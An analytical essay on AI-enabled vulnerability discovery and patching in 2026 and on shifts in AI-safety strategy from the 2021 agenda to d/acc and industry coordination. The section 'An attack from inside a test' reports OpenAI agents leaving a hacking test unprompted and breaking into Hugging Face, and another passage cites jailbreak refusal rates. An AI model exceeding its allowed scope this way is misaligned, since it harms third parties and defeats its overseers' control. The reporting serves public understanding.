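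Citizens would probably need a strong government to break up such a company or make it share its technology. But a government that strong might take over the company's AI, so the legislature and the courts would need enough technical expertise to notice and enough independence to stop it.

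## Cyberdefense as a test of both models

Cybersecurity is the best practical test of the two models, because both call for AI that finds and repairs software flaws. AI companies in this field have already had to decide whom to trust with a dangerous capability. By late 2026, AI was finding thousands of serious flaws, and people were repairing them much more slowly.

A software flaw stays dangerous until the owner of every affected machine installs a fix. Before that, a defender has to find the flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, and the software's maintainers have to write and release a patch. The finder usually keeps the details private in the meantime. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry convention as publishing them 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner. Different people are responsible for each step, and finding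 flaws faster protects nobody if the patches are never installed.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its counterpart for health research ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in real software. Seven teams competed in the final in August 2025.

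The organizers had planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11. Patches took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

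DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares this with the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a task could be as small as proving that a flaw exists, so $152 is not the cost of a repair. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending on computing and language models as $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 repairs of planted and real flaws. One system working alone would probably have spent less, because seven teams were hunting for the same flaws. Neither the $152 nor the $6,600 includes the cost of building the systems.

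The contest also left out the slowest steps. No one had to persuade maintainers to accept the patches for the planted flaws or get users to install them.

All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the announcement. DARPA and its partner then offered $1.4 million more to teams that used their systems on important real software. By the time this follow-up ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Government funding for tools that anyone can run is close to what Buterin wants, although much of the money came from a military agency.

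### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company feared that attackers would use the model the same way, so it kept it from the public and gave it to selected defenders. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. More than 40 other organizations got access.

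In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations, based in over 15 countries. Many worked in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare.

After a month, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies like these can move quickly because they own the code and pay the people who repair it.

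Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells security tools, and outsiders cannot yet check them all. When VulnCheck, a security company, looked at Anthropic's public record of disclosures almost three weeks after it appeared, the record listed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published security advisories. Some checking will be possible later because Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding, a short code computed from the details. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they have not been changed.

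### The repair backlog

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. By May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to totals quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

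Over those five months, the number of reports rose by about 149 a week and the number of patches by about 23. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent them no more reports.

This may be too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some describe flaws that don't exist. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many duplicates before the November update, so the number of reports may have grown faster than the totals suggest.

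Another backlog builds up before reports reach maintainers. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the roughly 6,000 confirmed flaws on to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known or not worth fixing, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report others.

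Daniel Stenberg handles vulnerability reports as the lead developer of curl, a file transfer tool with billions of installations. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, recalls that curl stopped paying for reports in February because so many were AI fabrications about code that didn't exist. Later reports were mostly accurate, which made them more work. Each takes hours or days to assess, partly because AI is good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they matter for security. Several people may also run the same tools and report the same flaw. Once the team confirms a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

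His team eventually needed a rest. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, curl stopped accepting security reports in July 2026 and resumed on August 3. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

If assessment is the bottleneck, finders can help most by doing more of it themselves. Microsoft and GitHub tried this on six open-source projects. Their system flagged 9,791 possible problems. After removing duplicates, sorting the rest automatically and having specialists check what remained, they sent maintainers only 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. OpenAI runs a similar program, Patch the Planet, with the security company Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 issues found in 65 projects, 661 patches written and 458 accepted.

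| Program | Findings counted | Fixed or accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to November 2, 2026 | 5,087 reports sent | 629 | 12% |
| OpenAI and Trail of Bits, undated | 1,885 issues found | 458 | 24% |
| Microsoft and GitHub, to November 15, 2026 | 99 reports sent | 55 | 56% |

The shares are not directly comparable because Microsoft and GitHub started counting after discarding 99% of their candidates, while OpenAI's issues still needed checking. The experiment was also very small. But the results fit Stenberg's account, since maintainers fixed most of what they received when someone else had already checked it.

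### Whether AI can write the patches

Letting AI write the patches saves less time than it seems to, because maintainers must check each patch and replace the ones that fail. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a study's co-author about how often AI-written patches succeed, and its title gives the main result. Suppose a maintainer needs two hours to check an AI patch and three to write one from scratch. If half the AI patches fail, using them takes an average of 3.5 hours per flaw, half an hour more than writing every patch from scratch. If nine in ten work, the average falls to 2.3 hours.

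A patch that fixes a vulnerability can still slow a program down or make it incompatible with others, so maintainers must consider these effects too. The AI Cyber Challenge could score a patch within minutes because the organizers had set the tests in advance, but a volunteer whose code runs in a million products has no complete set of tests for them all.

Maintainers could also leave many flaws alone. Jay Gazlay, an official at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said in October 2026 that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, he wants agencies to focus on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers are known to have used. A platform called Gold Eagle is preparing to use AI to identify which of hundreds of thousands of reports deserve attention. Sorting these reports is a good job for a central institution, because thousands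 of small teams would otherwise each have to judge the same flaws.

The sorting would need frequent revision, though, because a flaw that is safe to ignore today may become urgent when attackers get a better model. Gazlay also said his team had used a leading AI model to turn a relatively minor flaw, which could only make a service unavailable, into one that let an intruder run commands remotely.

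### From a patch to a protected machine

OpenAI and a team of researchers discovered a severe flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large part of the web. IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* reports that the flaw had existed since 2014, and that in October 2026 the NSA and the FBI told users to patch their systems or take them offline. Some government sites in Europe and elsewhere went offline because their operators feared that hackers would attack before they could install the patch, according to The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*. The agencies could warn everyone at once, but thousands of separate owners had to patch their own systems.

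Owners are usually much slower than that. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* describes an IBM and Red Hat report that cites two studies. In one, serious flaws in applications took an average of about 55 days to fix. In the other, about half of the flaws in third-party components were still there after 358 days.

The same report estimates that a flaw in a popular Java component might be present in about 285,000 applications, and that fixing them separately could take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million. That is 20 hours and $2,500 for each application, a modest sum for a bank but perhaps not for a village water utility. Where machines share a network, one owner who can't afford the update may also expose the others to attack.

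Attackers, meanwhile, can now use AI to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, in hours. This used to take an experienced professional weeks or months. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from public clues, so keeping the details secret before disclosure gives less protection than it used to. Open-source patches are among these clues. Although a patch protects users who install it, releasing it endangers the rest because the change in the code shows what was wrong.

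Experts disagree about how much harm will follow. Stenberg told Reuters that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare, expects a couple of years in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling". Gazlay observed that attackers still mostly get in with familiar methods, which supports Stenberg's view for now. But the PHP scramble shows that defenders have to act before they know how much harm to expect.

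### Limits on Astra and the Daybreak program

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of restricted model access, both for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions on security work. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially to find and exploit flaws. Applicants have to verify their identity, accept monitoring and legally attest to how they will use the model.

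OpenAI found a large difference between the tiers when it tested its models on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. Its general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2% with Daybreak Blue, while the special model in Daybreak Red completed 95%.

A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, followed in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies it as the company's first model with critical cyber capability, meaning it can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI would block Astra's advanced cyber functions in the public version and give them first to a small group of testers, then to Daybreak Blue members. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but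 that OpenAI declined to name them.

The block is imperfect. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also screens requests and watches suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower.

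OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support. The company wants water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to use the money within six months, starting in the United States. It had already approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces for Daybreak. The following week, OpenAI promised every verified government body in the United States Daybreak Blue at half price.

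### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model helps only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from the leading American companies.

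On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had them attack simulated company networks. In one simulation, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack active defenders.

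The overall lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. This lag is the defenders' adaptation buffer. Mythos Preview reached its first partners in early April 2026, so an average lag would have made an equivalent model available to everyone between early August and early November. The organizations that joined in June would have had two months less to adapt. Astra's buffer, counted from early September, would end between early January and early April 2027. OpenAI's six-month subsidy runs until early March, so attackers could catch up before defenders have used the full subsidy.

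AISI warned that its estimate does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large jump. Later evidence supports that caution, with The Decoder reporting that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

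Even the longer estimates are short compared with the time owners take to install fixes. With a half-life of 358 days and a steady pace, owners would fix about 21% of affected applications within four months and about 34% within seven. These figures assume that a patch exists on the first day, which is too optimistic given the backlog. Owners can move faster for a flaw as alarming as the one in PHP, but they can't do that for thousands of flaws.

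Some protections don't depend on patches. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings for networks, and keeping detailed logs so that defenders can spot an intruder. Small organizations can afford these measures, which still work when an attacker has found a flaw that no defender knows about.

### An attack from inside a test

A head start also depends on the companies keeping their own models under control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. Without being ordered to, they went outside the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

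OpenAI's selection of outside users did not protect Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it applied to its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, but the agents were running without them. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, network controls and monitoring. Those changes reduce the hazard at its source, but the next target will still need its own defenses because it can't inspect an AI company's test environment and may not know that a test is under way.

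### Companies that choose the defenders

Neither model describes this arrangement well. The 2021 agenda called for better tools for public institutions, but here governments are customers and advisers, and a company decides who may use the tool. Buterin wants protections that people can run without permission, but both Glasswing and Daybreak require an application or an invitation. Defenders operate the tools, but the companies build them, set the rules and can withdraw access.

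The case for letting companies choose who gets access to a model is that attackers have to wait for it. In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos safely, and a company can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Many people without access also benefit. For example, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, using a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. One team with one model was enough to find the flaw, and the patch is available to everyone who uses the library.

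But small defenders also have to wait for the tools. Anthropic estimates that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to protect the most people with the fewest partners, but by that measure a country of ten million could never qualify through software that only its own hospitals or tax offices use. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, while Glasswing had about 200 partners.

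OpenAI's program reaches more small organizations, but it begins with American ones, and the company plans to extend it next only to "partner countries." A foreign defender also depends on the American government. Anthropic's website has a statement about a US export control directive to suspend all access to two of its later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A ministry that had built its defenses around either model would have had no say in the decision.

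The companies have commercial reasons to prefer some defenders to others. Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive security a critical source of revenue. OpenAI may have chosen its testers well, but outsiders can't judge while the names are secret. An independent panel could publish the criteria and hear appeals from defenders the company turned down. This would slow the process by perhaps a few weeks, a significant delay when the head start may last only four months.

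Free tools like those from the AI Cyber Challenge avoid the problem of selecting who gets access, and poorer countries can benefit from scans of open-source software without joining any program. Anthropic's list of disclosed flaws includes a serious one in DHIS2, which many lower-income countries use to manage health data. Their health ministries didn't need Anthropic's approval to benefit from the discovery, but they do need staff who can install the update, which neither a better model nor wider access to one will provide.

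## Why the emphasis moved after 2021

The fourth area of the 2021 agenda combined cyberdefense with forecasts and advice for political leaders. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both running large cyberdefense programs, while the forecasts and advice had attracted far less attention. In the same years, a conference day took Buterin's term d/acc as its name, a startup program used a slightly altered version, and the foundation that controls OpenAI began to fund "resilience". The emphasis did move, but the dates and the participants' own words suggest that few people changed their minds, and that Buterin himself moved partway toward central measures.

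### Authors, readers and money

Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt were at the University of California, Berkeley, when they wrote the 2021 paper with Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. In the later forum post, Hendrycks and his co-author explain that the paper addressed academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The paper's restraint is therefore poor evidence that Hendrycks and his colleagues worried less in 2021 than Buterin did in 2023.

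Forecasting for leaders was also a niche topic, so it could lose prominence without anyone abandoning it. Hendrycks and his co-author wrote in 2022 that few people cared about superforecasting, "let alone ML for forecasting", and the only current work they mentioned was a set of benchmarks their own group was developing.

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* had a wider range of readers. Those he thanked for comments included Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2023) covered the essay as a reply to Andreessen and a sign that Buterin's influence now reached well beyond cryptocurrency. The essay also reached people who build the most powerful AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted in *Import AI 351* that he had wrongly typecast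 Buterin as an "all-gas" libertarian. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, summarized the essay for newsletter readers as a case for building defensive technologies rather than giving governments control of AI.

Buterin also had money to spend, while the 2021 paper offered research ideas but no grants. A large windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu had paid for two organizations in 2021. One of them, Balvi, funds vaccines, cheap tests and the early detection of epidemics, and requires its projects to be open source.

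### Defense without decentralization

The first large program based on Buterin's idea used only part of it. In May 2024, *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a course for founders of defensive technology companies. Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First (EF), a London investor that helps people start companies. EF would pay founders' living expenses for 12 weeks and could then invest $125,000 for 8% of each company, valuing it at about $1.6 million. It would add another $125,000 that converts into shares later.

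Clifford's def/acc program was for defense, but it had a good deal of central power behind it. He recommended Buterin's essay and quoted its passage on choosing the direction of technology. But he defined def/acc as building technology to protect people from the biggest threats, and the word "decentralized" does not appear in his announcement. Among other questions, he asked founders what tools governments will need against terrorists with powerful hacking abilities. His advisers included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Kate Bingham, who had chaired the UK's Vaccine Taskforce, and Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser. Clark also agreed to help, and Microsoft offered the startups cloud computing credits.

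Two days after Clifford's post, the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* promised grants to make society more resilient to AI. The AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, would run the program. The institute reasoned that the risks depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model itself. Hendrycks and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2021, and both used the word "systemic". But the institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* traces the approach to research on technology in society and to safety engineering, so the shared word may be a coincidence.

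According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was worth £4 million, and the AI Security Institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications, each for up to £200,000. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists the winners. One team would study AI disinformation during security incidents and how to prevent public disorder, another would design a way to investigate AI accidents and learn from them, and a third would examine AI agents that run telecom networks. Judging by their titles, none of the projects would build a forecasting tool for ministers. A central institution was funding resilience, but not the tools for leaders that the 2021 agenda had recommended.

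The word "decentralized" was still in use at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, in November 2024. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* names Buterin as one of four organizers and lists speakers from Community Notes and the prediction market Polymarket. The themes ranged from pandemic prevention to brain technology and "decentralized AI". Buterin (2024) gave a ten-minute talk there, *The d/acc Vision*, and wrote afterwards in *d/acc* that people from very different fields had enjoyed learning about each other's work. As an organizer, he was hardly neutral, but the day did bring together fields that rarely meet.

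The largest sums came later from an unlikely source, the OpenAI Foundation. The Next Web (2026) reported in March that the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion that year, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba would become its head of AI resilience. OpenAI listed his priorities as child protection, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Zaremba later announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants.

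| Program | Announced | Money | Who chooses the projects | Decentralization a listed aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| def/acc at Entrepreneur First | May 2024 | $250,000 per company | An investor | No |
| UK systemic AI safety grants | May 2024 | Up to £8.5 million in total | A government institute | No |
| d/acc Discovery Day | 2024 | No grants | Buterin and three co-organizers | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience work | March 2026 | Over $130 million in preparation | A foundation that controls an AI company | No |

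Some of what the OpenAI Foundation wants to fund would fit on Buterin's list. Its *Resilienza nell’era dell’IA* names protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and earlier detection of outbreaks, all of which work against many different pathogens. It also calls for making it harder for malicious people to obtain expertise and materials, which requires somebody to control access to them.

Zaremba told the technology journalist Alex Heath that "there is no way to align fire" or electricity, so people have to be resilient to the outcomes. Heath took this to mean that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable and something to withstand. Unlike fire, however, OpenAI's models have a maker that decides what they can do and when to release them. An AI company also has an obvious interest in a view of safety that makes other people responsible for much of the work. The foundation's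 interest in model safety partly answers this concern, and the grants could pay for good air filters whatever the motive.

### What the arrival of ChatGPT explains

The simplest explanation for the shift is that capable AI reached the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Buterin published his essay a year later. He told 80,000 Hours that AI's progress from 2022 to 2023 felt like a sea change, while the following year felt more incremental. He thought the big trigger for many people to see that AI could be scary came in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a user "You are an enemy of mine and of Bing".

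This is direct evidence of why people became interested in AI safety, but not of why some of them preferred distributed defense. The same leap also got governments involved. Clifford spent part of 2023 advising the British government on its new AI institute and helping to lead negotiations for its AI safety summit, held the same month Buterin's essay appeared. Public alarm in 2023 arguably favored central institutions, if it favored either model.

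The defensive projects also predate the alarm about AI. Balvi was funded in 2021, when pandemics were the pressing danger, and Sandbrink and colleagues revived differential technology development in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Buterin wrote in his 2023 essay that his philosophy would apply well even if fears about AI proved largely unfounded. ChatGPT gave d/acc a much larger audience, but Buterin already held most of the ideas.

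### Fear of power and loss of trust

Fear of concentrated power is a better-supported motive. When 80,000 Hours asked Buterin why people on both sides liked his essay, he replied that he took seriously both the danger of a totalitarian world government and the danger that AI would kill everyone. The people who most feared such a government had heard many AI safety proposals that seemed to make one more likely.

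Clark described the same reaction as it was happening, in December 2023. He noted a general push for more control over AI, including an executive order from President Biden, European legislation and Chinese rules on generative models. He expected every such action to produce an opposite one. His example was Shoggoth Systems, an anonymous network for distributing software and AI models without a central host that a regulator could shut down. On this account, the push for stronger institutions helped create demand for distributed defense.

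It is harder to tell whether the fear grew. Buterin had been building alternatives to central control since he helped found Ethereum almost a decade earlier. His online polls, in which respondents opposed an AI monopoly, came from a single month, so there is no earlier result to compare them with. OpenAI's board crisis that November gave him a new example of what he already feared.

A related explanation is that people lost trust in institutions. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, suggested that trust in authority might drive disagreements about AI more than technical arguments do. He linked his own fairly high trust to growing up in Australia under one of the more benevolent governments. Buterin agreed and added that governments distrust each other too. He thought many countries restrict American technology partly because they fear American spying, so an approach to AI safety that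 needs no trusted center might appeal to them as well as to libertarians.

Childhood experience is a good explanation of why two people disagree, but a weaker one of a change after 2021, because people's childhoods were the same before and after that year. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who trusted the federal government all or most of the time fell from 24% in 2021 to 16% in 2023, then rose to 22% in 2024. So trust was already very low when Hendrycks and colleagues proposed tools for political leaders, and it was recovering slightly when Clifford started def/acc.

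Buterin did become gloomier about institutions. In January 2025 he wrote that many powerful actors who had at least sometimes acted on high-minded principles were now openly pursuing their own or their tribe's interests. He also thought the political backlash against compulsory Covid measures might last for decades. He wrote this more than a year after his first essay, so it may explain why he continued his argument but not why he began it.

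### Investors and donors want different things

Investors have a reason to prefer consumer products to advice for governments. Suppose 200 governments each pay $100,000 a year for a forecasting tool. That is $20 million a year, about the most that market could reach at that price. If 10 million households each spend $50 a year on air filters, that market is worth $500 million a year. An investor will probably prefer the filters, even if the forecasts would save more lives.

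Clifford's career seems to fit this explanation. He wrote that when he returned to EF after the summit, he asked himself what he could do in the private sector and decided to help people build defensive companies. But he had spent his whole career at EF before his time in government, so going back doesn't necessarily mean he had lost faith in public institutions. He contrasted "blunting the spear" (banning or regulating a technology) with "strengthening the shield", and called better defenses close to a free lunch whatever one thinks of regulation. No investor in the program has said publicly that advising ministers was a bad business, so the effect of money remains an inference.

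Money may explain the missing word better than it explains the shift itself. Investors are happy to pay for defense, but they have less reason to pay for decentralization, because a protection that anyone can copy and run is hard to charge for. In *d/acc*, Buterin complains that the leading projects in most of the fields he covers, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, are proprietary, which reduces public trust in them.

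Cryptocurrency donors did not behave like typical investors. Balvi gave money away and required open-source results. Buterin also has his own reason for addressing builders. He told 80,000 Hours that people usually expect activists' arguments to change the law and the law to change behavior, but that ideas can also directly change what people want to build. He said these builders are very far from maximizing profit, and that many want to save the world and especially want to be the one who saves it. His comments are direct evidence of a preference for products over policy, but they attribute it to vanity and idealism at least as much as to money.

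### SB 1047 and the turn to deterrence

Hendrycks, the lead author of the 2021 agenda, moved away from distributed defense, whereas some of the agenda's supporters should have moved toward it if people had changed their minds. In 2024 the political arm of his organization, the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The bill would have required developers to safety-test any model that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing one, before releasing it. Developers who took too little care could also have been liable for the resulting harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

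Buterin disagreed with the many critics who called the bill a threat to open-source AI, because its cost thresholds would have exempted all but the most powerful models. He objected in *d/acc* that the bill was "overfitted to the present-day situation", meaning that it suited the AI of 2024 too closely to last. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model, V3, for a reported $6 million, 6% of the threshold. (That figure covers only the final training run, not the research before it.) OpenAI's o1 had also made training cost a poorer guide to what a model could do, because it uses much more computing power while it answers a question.

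The objection is stronger against a threshold set as a fixed sum of money than against regulation in general. A legislature could let an agency revise the threshold every year, but Buterin would probably like that less because it would give a central institution more discretion. Newsom raised a similar concern in his veto message, where he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

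Hendrycks went further in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Besides keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, they proposed a form of deterrence between states. If one country tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by attacking its data centers. Because each country would expect this, none could safely try to dominate the others. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

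This kind of deterrence is much further from d/acc than anything in the 2021 agenda, since a handful of governments would make the threats and the decisions. It also makes the agenda's concern about misperception more urgent. A government that wrongly believes a rival is three months from dominance may bomb a data center for no reason, while one that wrongly believes the rival is three years away may act too late. A state that relied on such deterrence would badly need the forecasts and advice that Hendrycks recommended in 2021.

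Even here, both camps objected to a race for dominance. Two months earlier, Buterin had criticized a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits on its computing hardware. Buterin thought this might combine the flaws of a race with those of centralization. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also thought a bid for dominance would backfire. They wanted to prevent one with threats, whereas Buterin favored the hard work of negotiating equal limits for everyone.

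Schmidt advised Clifford's def/acc founders in 2024 and helped write a strategy of deterrence in 2025. He may have seen no contradiction, since a government can threaten its rivals while startups build better filters. Buterin's clearest change was to accept liability rules and, in an emergency, an international pause in computing. So the people whose views can be followed over several years either kept their position or moved toward central measures. They are only a few prominent people, and a survey of researchers could show something else. But their records best support the explanation that different people became prominent while few changed their minds.

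### Back toward coordination in 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. One reason Amodei gave was that AI had begun to contribute to building better AI "across the industry". Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. This may have made other executives more receptive, but that is an inference from the timing.

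On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its terms concern how companies supervise themselves rather than how fast they develop AI, which may be why Meta could sign two weeks after Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

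These measures would put more responsibility on a few companies, their auditors and perhaps governments. None would give a household or a hospital a new protection of its own. They also didn't persuade Buterin, who by November reportedly thought slowing AI down was hopeless.
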